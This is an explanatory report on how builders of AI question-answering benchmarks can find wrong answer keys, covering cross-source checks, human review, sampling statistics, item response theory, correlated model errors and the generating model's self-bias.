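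Wikidata receives around ten edits a second, too many for volunteers to check each one. In tests on past edits, Trokhymovych and colleagues' detection model reduced the share of edits people would have to review from 55% to 29%, with a target of catching 99% of vandalism. A benchmark builder could also wait a few weeks and keep only facts still present in a third snapshot. This would remove false entries that editors had corrected in the meantime, but the questions would be less recent.

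### When the wording loses a constraint

The uniqueness test applies to the query, but the tested model receives only the English question. Suppose the wording step drops the condition about the town council and produces "Which architect was born in Harwick?" That question has three answers, but the query still returns only Ruth Dunn, so rerunning it won't reveal the mistake.

Cattaneo and colleagues had annotators rate how well 150 questions matched their queries, with two people rating each question. The question matched the query in 85% of the ratings, mostly matched in 11%, and did not match in 4%. No question received the lowest rating from both people. Longer chains were harder to word. For questions based on one fact, 96% of the ratings were full matches, compared with 64% for chains of four facts, although the sample had only seven four-fact chains.

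Before this audit, the team had kept only questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly twice when given the supporting facts. That check can catch garbled wording, but it may miss a constraint dropped from the question. A model that receives only the facts about Ruth Dunn will probably answer "Ruth Dunn" to the shortened question as well.

Names can cause the same problem, because a query identifies each person or place by a unique number, while a question uses a name that others may share. Li removed questions with shared names or ambiguous labels, which reduced the set from 1,400 questions to 1,311.

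A more direct check would be to translate the finished question back into a query and compare the results. *GRASP* (2025) describes a system that could do this, in which a language model explores the database while it writes the query. The translation can also go wrong. For the question "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?", the paper reports that a model without such help never produced a completely correct query. A mismatch would therefore be a reason to recheck the question, not proof that its wording is wrong.

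## Comparing several sources and having people decide

Checking a question against its source document or database can only catch mistakes made after someone wrote that source. If the Harwick page gives the wrong year, the generator's quote will match the page and the answer key will still be wrong. Comparing the page with a second source can reveal the error, because someone who researched the same fact separately is unlikely to have made the same mistake. When the two sources disagree, a person can find out which is right or drop the question.

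AmbigQA is a question set in which each answer is supposed to be unique within Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* estimated that about 4% of its answers contradict something elsewhere in the same copy of the encyclopedia. Of the contradictions the team collected, 55% were about numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. Comparing an answer with a second article may expose such an error.

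### Two people and two websites

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions that people, not a model, wrote from web pages. Each writer supplied a link supporting the answer, and a second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. The team kept a question only if the two answers matched and the linked pages came from at least two website domains. Having a second person answer guards against misreadings and ambiguous wording, and requiring a second website guards against a mistake on a single page.

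To estimate how many errors remained, the team had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong, and the team read all 56:

- in 15 cases the grader had rejected a correct answer;
- in 7 the third person had answered incompletely, for instance with only a year;
- in 6 the third person had contradicted their own source;
- in the remaining 28 the question or its key was at fault.

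The error rate was therefore about 3%. Counting every mismatch as a bad question would have doubled that rate. Some of the real faults were conflicts between reputable sources. For example, Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

The estimate could also be too low. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and if all three people read the same mistaken article, they will agree on the wrong answer.

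### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

*SimpleQA Verified* is a smaller version that a Google team made by cleaning the original set:

| Step | Questions left | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | – | – |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 1,231 | balance |
| Questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 224 | duplication |
| Questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 207 | duplication |
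| Pages whose publishers restrict AI use | 1,855 | 809 | publishers' choices |
| Even mix of topics and answer types | 1,218 | 637 | balance |
| Conflicts and ambiguity, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 101 | error |
| Conflicts, numeric answers | 1,073 | 44 | error |
| Hardest 1,000 kept | 1,000 | 73 | difficulty |

Only 145 of the 3,326 removals (4%) were for suspected errors, while 2,299 were for balance or duplication. The 77% reduction therefore doesn't mean that most of SimpleQA was wrong.

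Still, 145 is 12% of the 1,218 questions that reached the error checks, four times the original estimate of 3%. The two figures measure different things. Some of the 145 had sources that disagreed about a number, which doesn't prove the key was wrong. The earlier steps also favoured questions that leading models had missed, and models are more likely to "miss" a question whose key is wrong.

The team allowed only one question per page to keep individual writers' interests from dominating the test. SimpleQA, for example, had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The rule also limits the damage from a bad page to one question. To find near-duplicates, the team first compared embeddings, with a similarity cutoff of 0.77. It then compared the questions' words, giving rare words more weight, and read the pairs that scored above 0.4.

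To check for errors, the team compared the original links with answers from several models that could search the web. Where the answer was not a number, the team removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported more than one answer, and corrected answer keys and links where it could. For numbers, a model that could run code judged whether every source's figure was within 5% of the answer key. People therefore made only some of the decisions, and they would not have seen a conflict that all the searches missed.

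A 5% margin requires an exact match for small whole numbers but not for large ones. If the key is 12, no other whole number is within the margin. If the key is 2,111,578, the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, a source can differ by 100,000 and still count as agreeing.

The team then wrote acceptable ranges into the numeric keys. It sorted 201 answers by how much tolerance they needed:

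- 89 had to match exactly, mostly counts of 50 or less;
- 84 had a margin of about 1%;
- 12, generally above 10,000, had a margin of about 5%;
- 16 were codes or errors, for which a range made no sense.

These ranges don't quite fit the conflict check. If the key is a count of 40 and another source gives 42, the question survives, but a model that answers 42 is marked wrong. They did make the scoring fairer, though. The 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour has a key of 105 km, and a model that answered 103 km is now right, because the range is 103 to 107. Adding ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% without removing a single question. (The team also changed the grader's instructions.)

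In a final manual review, the team corrected dates that were more or less precise than the question required, such as a full date where the question asked for a month and year. It also repaired or removed dead and irrelevant links. A dead link prevents others from checking a key, even if the key is correct. The paper reports how many questions the team removed but not how many keys it corrected, so we can't tell how many of the final 1,000 questions originally had wrong keys.

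### Three researchers who have not seen the key

Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, used people more heavily. Their benchmark has 900 hand-written research tasks, many of which have a list as the answer. One asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. The team verified the keys in three phases:

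1. Three reviewers each researched the task without seeing the key.
2. The team compared their answers with the key.
3. Where they differed, the team decided whether the key needed changing, the reviewer was wrong or the task was ambiguous. It removed the ambiguous tasks.

Hiding the key matters most for lists. A reviewer who has the key can confirm each country on it without noticing that one is missing, but a reviewer who builds the list from scratch may find it. The third phase is better than a majority vote because a single reviewer who disagrees may have found something the others overlooked.

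However, the three researchers may all rely on the same source. The task about countries specifies World Bank data from 2023, so all three reviewers have to consult the same figures. Having three reviewers protects the key against misreading and poor filtering, but not against an error in the World Bank's data. Such an error matters less here because the question asks what the World Bank reports. Gupta and colleagues also warn that keys may go out of date when websites change or disappear, and that the benchmark will need periodic manual review.

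### Several pages can be one source

Comparing websites only helps if they got their information separately. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give an example with sources that list the employers of five researchers. With three independent sources, a majority vote gets four employers right and leaves the fifth undecided. When two more sources copy the least accurate of the three, one of them with a change, the same vote gets three of the five wrong.

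The paper suggests detecting copying by looking for shared mistakes, as a teacher does with multiple-choice tests. Two accurate sources will agree on true facts, but they are unlikely to make the same errors independently. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), a method that estimated copying between sources of flight data corrected about 550 values, half of the mistakes made by majority vote. Such methods need many facts from each source, though, and a benchmark builder may have only two pages and one date.

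Copying is common in news, which many generated benchmarks use. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and many articles' copies would have been outside it. In a labelled sample of matches, the most common cause was news agency stories, followed by articles shared between papers with the same owner. The detector missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded, so copies are likely to become harder to find.

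A rule that requires two website domains, like SimpleQA's, would count many of these copies as separate sources. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test that requires a claim to have support from at least two independent "evidence roots", the places where the information originated. They examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant that an automatic check had accepted as correct. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web addresses that led back to the same root.

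Leaving the comparison to a model can make this worse. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people, so the models had little information beyond the supplied news reports. With one report, Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims. With three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted 90%, and adding a note that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims with three copies but none when the note was added. A stronger model may therefore handle copies properly if the benchmark's builder first finds out where they came from and tells the model.

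### Corrections that the copies lack

Even an official source can be wrong, and its correction may not spread as far as the error. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, studied European Union laws for which the EU later published a correction. For example, the French text of one directive required certain records to be kept for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two. The original text stays online, so an answer key taken from it would be wrong even though it matched its source.

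Gracia searched a large collection of French and Italian web pages for 1,764 of the corrected errors and found that at least 124 still appeared, nearly all on sites not run by the EU. A later check lowered the count to about 116. A benchmark builder who checks a second website could therefore find the old wording there and take it for confirmation.

He also asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on the correction, without giving them any documents. Most of the 295 answers matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) gave the uncorrected version. The uncertainty range is wide, from 31% to 60%, because answers to the same question tend to agree. The share was 53% for corrections to the scope of a provision, the most debatable kind, and 32% for the rest.

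When Gracia showed the models both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, mostly because they favoured whichever passage came second. When each passage had a date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. So the date and status of a source can matter more to a benchmark builder than the number of pages that agree.

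A single AI model wrote the study's questions and made nearly all the judgements, and the only human reviewer, a law student, checked just the examples. The study also had no comparison questions about passages that had never needed correcting, so the 45% doesn't show that models do worse on corrected texts than on other laws.

### An audit answers only the question it asks

A high pass rate from human reviewers may have little to do with whether the answers are true. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents 959 multiple-choice questions built to test whether misleading passages lead models to a wrong answer. Each question comes with three passages: one that supports the right answer, one that is true but about another time, place or entity, and one that is false.

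Two annotators independently reviewed the same 150 sampled questions, and both passed 149 of them. But their instructions were to assume that the source facts were correct and not to consult outside material. They checked whether the passages had the intended structure, such as whether the false passage differed from the correct one only in the answer. The one failure was a question about Jamie Elliott whose passages named James Harry Elliott, who might have been a different person.

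The result is good evidence that the passages follow the design, but no evidence that the sources are right. The team had checked facts against sources earlier, when two models screened 1,100 candidate questions and flagged 266. A human reviewer found no confirmed problem in 155 of the flagged questions, so human review helped keep sound questions as well as reject bad ones.

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) checked 481 answers against the Wikipedia tables they came from and found errors in 8 (1.7%). This error rate covers copying mistakes and ambiguous questions, but not answers copied correctly from a table that is wrong.

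### What a sample of 100 can show

Most builders can afford to check only a sample, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers find k bad items in a random sample of n, and p = k/n, a common 95% interval for the true error rate (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96. For 5 bad items in 100, this gives 6.7% plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, or between about 2% and 11%. A builder who reports "5% errors" from such a sample could have a benchmark with more than twice that many. Checking 400 items and finding 20 bad ones narrows the range to between 3.3% and 7.6%, so four times the work roughly halves the uncertainty.

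A benchmark can contain errors even when a sample of it has none. If the true error rate is r, the chance of drawing 100 correct items in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 3%, so a clean sample of 100 is still compatible with a 3% error rate. For a clean sample of n items, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

The formulas assume that errors are independent, but items from one page or one program can all be wrong for the same reason. *VeRA* (2026) describes an audit of generated maths problems in which reviewers found no errors in 209 variants. If the variants are treated as independent, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. But variants from the same family share the program that computes their answers, and counting each of the 149 families once raises the limit to 2.0%.

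The sample must also be random, or the builder must correct for how it was chosen. The MisleadQA audit covered 50 of the 192 questions about entities with the same name, but only 15 of the 200 about minimum wages on different dates. The one bad item was among those 50, so the uncorrected rate of 1 in 150 slightly overstates how common such faults are in the whole set.

### Reviewers' mistakes and their cost

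These intervals are also valid only if reviewers judge every item correctly. Suppose 8% of items are bad, and reviewers catch 60% of the bad ones and never reject a good one. They will report an error rate of 4.8%, and a larger sample won't correct this underestimate.

People can miss many errors when the material is difficult. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four-fifths of these tests had a planted error. The specialists got only 60.8% of the tests right. Only a fifth of the tests were sound claims, so at least about half of the mistakes must have been on claims with planted errors.

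The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which models challenged the labels with evidence and the specialists judged the dispute. This suggests that people are better at settling an argued disagreement than at checking a claim alone, although the models also improved between rounds. Short factual questions are much easier to check. In the SimpleQA check, the third person's own mistakes affected only 13 of 1,000 answers.

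The main objection to relying on people is the time it takes. Huang and colleagues note that a single research claim can take hours to check. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), one annotator needed 25 to 50 hours to review 20 records of AI research sessions, even though each judgement took only 10 to 20 seconds. If three people each spent ten minutes on every question in OKBench's one-day run of 2,350, the review would take 1,175 hours of work.

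A builder can save most of this time by sending people only the questions on which sources disagree, much as the *SimpleQA Verified* team did for non-numeric answers. However, sources that copy the same error agree with each other, so reviewers never see it. Also sending reviewers a random sample of the questions on which all sources agree would give the builder some idea of how many such errors remain, provided that reviewers trace each answer to its original source.

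## Finding wrong answers from the pattern of model responses

When all the sources repeat the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it, but a builder can find some of these mistakes by looking at how models answered the questions. A strong model has been trained on many accounts of a well-known fact, so it may answer correctly even if the builder's sources are wrong.

The main advantage of this method is that the data already exist. Every test run records which models matched which answer keys, although leaderboards usually show only the totals. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* is a public table of right and wrong answers from 71 models on 13,868 MMLU questions. Anyone can search it for suspicious answer keys without paying for model calls.

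The same search can find wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading errors, because all of them lead to good models being marked wrong. A builder can also repeat the search whenever stronger models are tested.

Whether an item is suspect depends on which models miss it, not on a low score alone, since hard questions have low scores too. When a question is hard but sound, the few models that match the answer key should mostly be strong ones. If the key is wrong, strong models should match it less often than weak ones, because they are more likely to know the right answer.

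### Item response theory

Item response theory was developed to measure human ability. It uses the record of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how each question behaves. In the four-parameter version, the probability that model m matches the key of item i is

P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) × σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as x increases. The other symbols are:

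- θₘ, the ability of the model, on a scale where the average tested model is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1;
- bᵢ, the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which P is halfway between c and d;
- aᵢ, its discrimination, or how sharply P changes around that point;
- cᵢ, its floor, the probability for a very weak model, which is often the chance of guessing right;
- dᵢ, its ceiling, the probability for a very strong model.

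On a four-option question with a = 2, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1, an average model matches the key 62.5% of the time. A model one standard deviation above average matches it 91% of the time, and a model one standard deviation below average matches it 34% of the time.

Simpler versions of the formula leave out the floor and the ceiling. Statisticians added the ceiling to allow for careless slips by capable test-takers, so it is normally close to 1 for a human exam. On a benchmark, a low ceiling means that even a very strong model would rarely match the answer key. The key may be wrong, or the question may be ambiguous or too hard for any current model.

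### A test for wrong keys

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the ceiling to test for wrong keys. They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which models that were better overall tended to do better, so that badly keyed items would have little influence on the estimates. They then held these estimates fixed and examined each item separately.

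Listing the items with the lowest estimated ceilings finds wrong keys fairly well. But nearly two-thirds of the estimates were almost exactly 1 and another 151 were almost exactly 0, so they don't rank items well within either group. The estimation can also settle on a poor solution. It gave one item with a wrong key a ceiling of 0.73, which is too high to look especially suspicious.

Land and Bikel therefore fit two curves to each item, one with the ceiling fixed at 1 and the other with it fixed at 0. With a ceiling of 1, the chance of matching the key can only rise with ability. With a ceiling of 0, the formula becomes c × (1 − σ(a(θ − b))), which can only fall. The item's score is

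Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

The fitted curve gives a probability to each model's actual result, right or wrong, and ℓ is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities over all the models. A positive score means the falling curve fits better, so the key is suspect.

In an invented example, a multiple-choice item asks when the present building of the Harwick library opened, and its key is wrongly set to 1874, the year the town founded the library. Of 50 weak models, 30 (60%) match the key, because the founding year is the date that appears most often next to the library's name in their training data. Of 50 strong models, which have learned about the building, only 5 (10%) match it.

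The rising curve that best fits these results is almost flat at the overall rate of 35%, which gives ℓ = −0.647. A falling curve can pass through both 60% and 10%, which gives ℓ = −0.499. The score is the difference, about 0.15. If the 100 models' answers are independent, they are nearly three million times (e^14.8) as probable under the falling curve. If the weak models had matched the key 25% of the time and the strong ones 60%, the rising curve would have fitted better, and the item would have looked hard but sound.

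### Results on seven benchmarks

Land and Bikel collected responses from 114 models, dating from 2023 to 2026, to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. They left out models whose right and wrong answers were too similar to another model's. Three of the benchmarks have four-option questions in science and maths. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the better of two or four responses and the answer key records which is supposed to be better.

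Among the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% had wrong keys. This figure excludes items where the choice was a matter of taste, some of which also appear on the list. Of all 874 items with positive scores, 81% were either mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the other items. Ranking items only by how often the ten strongest models missed the key did nearly as well, with wrong keys in 91.5% of the top 200. Most of the information therefore comes from the strong models' disagreement with the key, and the fitted curves add a little.

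GPT-5.4 produced most of the reference labels behind these percentages. It read up to three models' arguments for the key and up to three for the leading alternative, then decided whether the key was right. If strong models share a mistake, GPT-5.4 may make it too, and a correct key will then count as a detected error. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out a bias common to all strong models. Land and Bikel also reviewed the highest-scoring items by hand, except those in the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many real faults but sometimes accepted a key when the choice of answer was a matter of taste.

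The method also needs many models. With fewer of them, precision in the top 100 fell as follows:

| Models | Fitted curves | Misses by the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

A builder who has tried a new benchmark on only a dozen models may as well use the simple count.

It is less clear how well the method works on questions about web facts, because 842 of the 874 items with positive scores came from the preference benchmarks. Many of the faults in those items are specific to the preference format. For example, one benchmark pairs a short "better" response with a long "worse" one to test whether models favour length. In one pair, the request was for a program, but the "better" response just restated the request.

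The factual benchmarks contained some plain errors. In a GSM8K problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days, and the key gives a total of 150 apples instead of 240. Errors can also spread from one benchmark to another. In one item about prey dropped by a hawk, the key gives the length of the prey's curved path as 198.7 metres instead of 209.1. The mistake arose when the problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro, and a later benchmark copied it.

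The test can give a false alarm when weak models guess at random and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option. The strong models then match a correct key less often than the weak ones. Six of the 165 GPQA Diamond items had positive scores, and Land and Bikel treat them as false alarms of this kind because experts had written and validated the questions. They didn't have experts recheck the six keys, so some of those keys may be wrong.

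### Matching a wrong key as a sign of memorisation

A model that works out its own answers should usually disagree with a wrong key. If a model keeps matching wrong keys, it may have memorised them. Correct answers are much weaker evidence of memorisation, because a capable model would give them anyway.

Land and Bikel evaluated six reward models, which developers use to score responses while training other models. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key on 78% of the preference items that the test had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Most of these items offer two responses, so choosing at random would give roughly 50%.

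Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. One is accidental contamination. The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, which may overlap with the benchmarks. The other is that the developers fitted the model too closely to the benchmarks without training on the items. Published benchmarks can influence which synthetic data developers create and which version of a model they release. The responses aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the developers have not published the training data. A model might also follow the same rule of thumb as the benchmark's builders, such as favouring short answers, without seeing any of the items.

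When a model repeats a benchmark's wrong answer to a question about a web fact, whether this suggests contamination depends on where the error came from. Suppose the generator miscopied the Harwick library's date as 1917. A model that answers 1917 has probably seen the item, because no web page gives that year. If the error was already on the web page, the model may have learned it there. A single match could also be a guess, so a builder would need to see a model match many miscopied answers before suspecting memorisation.

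### Keys that every model rejects

A simpler method is to look for keys that every model rejects. Land and Bikel's test leaves these items out, because a unanimous result can't show whether strong models did worse than weak ones. They found 27 such items, read them by hand, and judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other 5 to be matters of taste.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied this method to 5,406 MMLU questions in a preprint of 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They used twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in every one. Even if the other six keys are right, 91% of the 69 disputed keys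 were wrong.

One of these questions is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

However, the method misses most errors. An earlier expert review called MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys in this set, and the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of the original keys. The method would have missed the other 51 (60%). A single model choosing a different option breaks unanimity, and that model may even have memorised the wrong key. If the method catches about 40% of errors throughout the set, the 63 confirmed errors suggest that about 157 keys (3%) are wrong.

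The evidence from medicine is weaker. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the answer key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%), but for only 60 of the 445 questions (13%) where the four leading models disagreed. Unanimous failure is therefore a much better sign of a faulty answer key than disagreement, but the twelve models may have been wrong on the other 39%. The true share could be higher, since Claude Opus 5.5 may share some of their mistakes.

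### Models often make the same mistakes

Agreement among models is strong evidence only if they rarely make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

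Models from the same developer shared more of their mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers. This is a problem for a method that relies mainly on strong models. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A hundred models may therefore provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. If the hundred in the Harwick example were equivalent to only twenty independent models, their answers would be about 19 times as probable under the falling curve, not three million times.

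Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers, because Kim and colleagues counted errors against MMLU's own keys. Suppose that 3% of the keys are wrong, that two models both answer those questions correctly, and that their real mistakes coincide only by chance. If each model misses 8% of all questions according to the key, they will appear to make the same mistake 58% of the time. Wrong keys could therefore explain much of the agreement between very strong models, but they can't explain the agreement between the Google and Writer models, which both missed about 22% of the questions. By the same calculation, those two would agree on only about 42% of their joint errors.

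*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) found that models shared mistakes on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. This fell to 26–27% after the team shuffled the answers between questions. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and that option differed from the answer key. The team calls these questions candidates for human review, which seems right because three models can easily agree by accident.

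A software error can also change the number of unanimous rejections. An earlier version of the team's program filled in some of the models' answers from the key, and fixing this multiplied the number by eleven.

If a builder set the answer keys by a majority vote of models, the models' shared mistakes would become part of the benchmark. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, so if the original keys were correct, replacing them with the majority's answers would have made nearly 16% of them wrong. The best single model was correct on 90.5% of the questions. At least one model was correct on 98.4%, but a builder could not have told which one from the votes alone.

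Repeated answers from one model are even weaker evidence. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B answer each medical question eight times. When all eight answers agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, 17.7% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, 22.3% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions. Agreement among a dozen different strong models would probably be more reliable, but the pattern suggests that agreement is much less reliable on very hard questions.

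A larger model can be more consistent without being more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 attempts per question by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on GPQA Diamond. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the attempts gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall.

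Using models from different developers seems an obvious remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36 they both accept 9.8%, and with 0.26 they both accept 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10% would help much more, reducing the shared errors to 4.2% even with a correlation of 0.36.

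Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models, using the models' internal activity rather than their written answers to determine their judgements. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Shared acceptance rose slightly when they used another method to read the activity. A builder should therefore choose accurate models first, then look for variety among them.

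The models should also answer separately. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) describes a test of AI agents that could consult each other on 2,000 medical questions. In one version, consultation raised the share of unanimous votes from 72% to 95%. The share of votes that were both unanimous and wrong rose from 15% to 26%.

### When to review an item and when to change its key

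The value of a unanimous rejection depends on how often the models also reject correct keys. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 30 of them with wrong keys, and a group of models unanimously rejects 12 of those 30. If the models reject 0.1% of the correct keys, that adds about one false alarm, and 12 of the 13 rejected keys are wrong. If they reject 2%, that adds about 19 false alarms, and only 12 of the 31 rejected keys are wrong.

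This may explain why the results differ so much between benchmarks. MMLU is easy for current models, and Yue and Vance's twelve models produced at most six false alarms in more than 5,000 questions. False alarms are probably much more common on expert-level medical questions.

Questions about recent events can also produce false alarms. Suppose the Harwick library moves in 2025, and a new item correctly gives 2025 as the year its present building opened. Strong models trained before the move will answer 1911, the year the old building opened, while weak models will guess. The chance of matching the key falls with ability, as it would if the key were wrong. A builder should therefore check whether the fact is newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs before suspecting the key. The method can also miss an error that is common on the web, because models that have learned the error will match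 the wrong key.

Even so, an item is worth reviewing if several accurate models, answering separately, reject it. In the invented benchmark, a reviewer finds one wrong key in every 33 items when reading at random, but one in every two or three when reading only the rejected items, even with the higher rate of false alarms.

A builder needs evidence beyond the models' agreement to change an answer key, such as a reliable source or a calculation. For example, anyone can check the length of the path in the hawk problem. Land and Bikel describe their results as "a review queue and not a relabeling". In Yue and Vance's study, the models' shared answer was right in most but not all of the settled cases (61 of 63). One of the other two cases had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option in the other.

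Models can help look for this evidence. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues also had the model search for documents that contradicted its unanimous answer and then answer again. The majority answer changed in 14.0–26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, but in only 3.3–5.5% of cases where it had been right. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers did not change, so an unchanged answer is not enough to justify a new key.

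Some items have no single correct key. One GSM8K problem is about the cost of hiring a carriage from 5 PM to 9 PM. One hour is free, the first paid hour costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The key is $75, which assumes each of the last two hours costs $30. Most models answer $105, because they double the price again for the last hour. Changing the key to $105 would mark the other reading wrong instead, so the builder should reword the question or drop it.

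If nobody can review the suspect items, a researcher can still remove them and test whether the conclusions change. The study of consulting agents removed 192 questions on which at least 90% of 27 answers were the same option and contradicted the key, and every result kept the same direction. Removing questions is safer than changing the keys to match the majority, which would give models credit for agreeing with each other. If only one model gave the right answer, it would lose the point, and a later check of the responses would miss the error because most strong models would match the new key.

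## Whether the generating model and the difficulty filter distort the benchmark

One language model writes the questions in a generated benchmark, and builders often use other models to discard questions that are too easy. Either step could distort the scores. The model that wrote the questions may score higher on them than its ability warrants, and a filter that keeps the questions that models get wrong may also keep questions with wrong answer keys.

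### Measuring self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call the generator's advantage self-bias. They first calculate a relative score, which is a model's accuracy on a benchmark divided by the average accuracy of a set of reference models. Self-bias is then

(relative score on the model's own benchmark) − (relative score on a human-made benchmark).

Suppose a model scores 66% on a benchmark it generated, where the reference models average 60%. On a human-made benchmark it scores 50%, the same as the reference models' average. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is the difference, 0.10.

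In the main experiment, seven models each wrote a maths benchmark and a language-understanding benchmark, and all seven took every test. MATH and MMLU-Pro were the human-made benchmarks for comparison. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding.

The figures for individual models are less reliable, because some models were probably trained on the human-made questions. That raises their score on the human-made benchmark and makes their self-bias look too small. The average isn't affected, because the seven models were also the reference set, so their relative scores on any benchmark average exactly 1 regardless of which models were trained on its questions.

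The relative score also depends on difficulty, which is a more serious weakness. A model that scores 15 points above an average of 75% has a relative score of 1.2, but one that scores 15 points above an average of 30% has a relative score of 1.5. If stronger models write harder tests, part of the measured self-bias comes from difficulty rather than from a match between a model and its own questions.

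### Where the advantage comes from

Yuan and colleagues tested three possible causes separately. To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword human-written questions. For topic, they used each model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for people, reword and answer them. For wrong answer keys, they kept the human-written questions and had each model supply the keys.

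| Cause | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Topic | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

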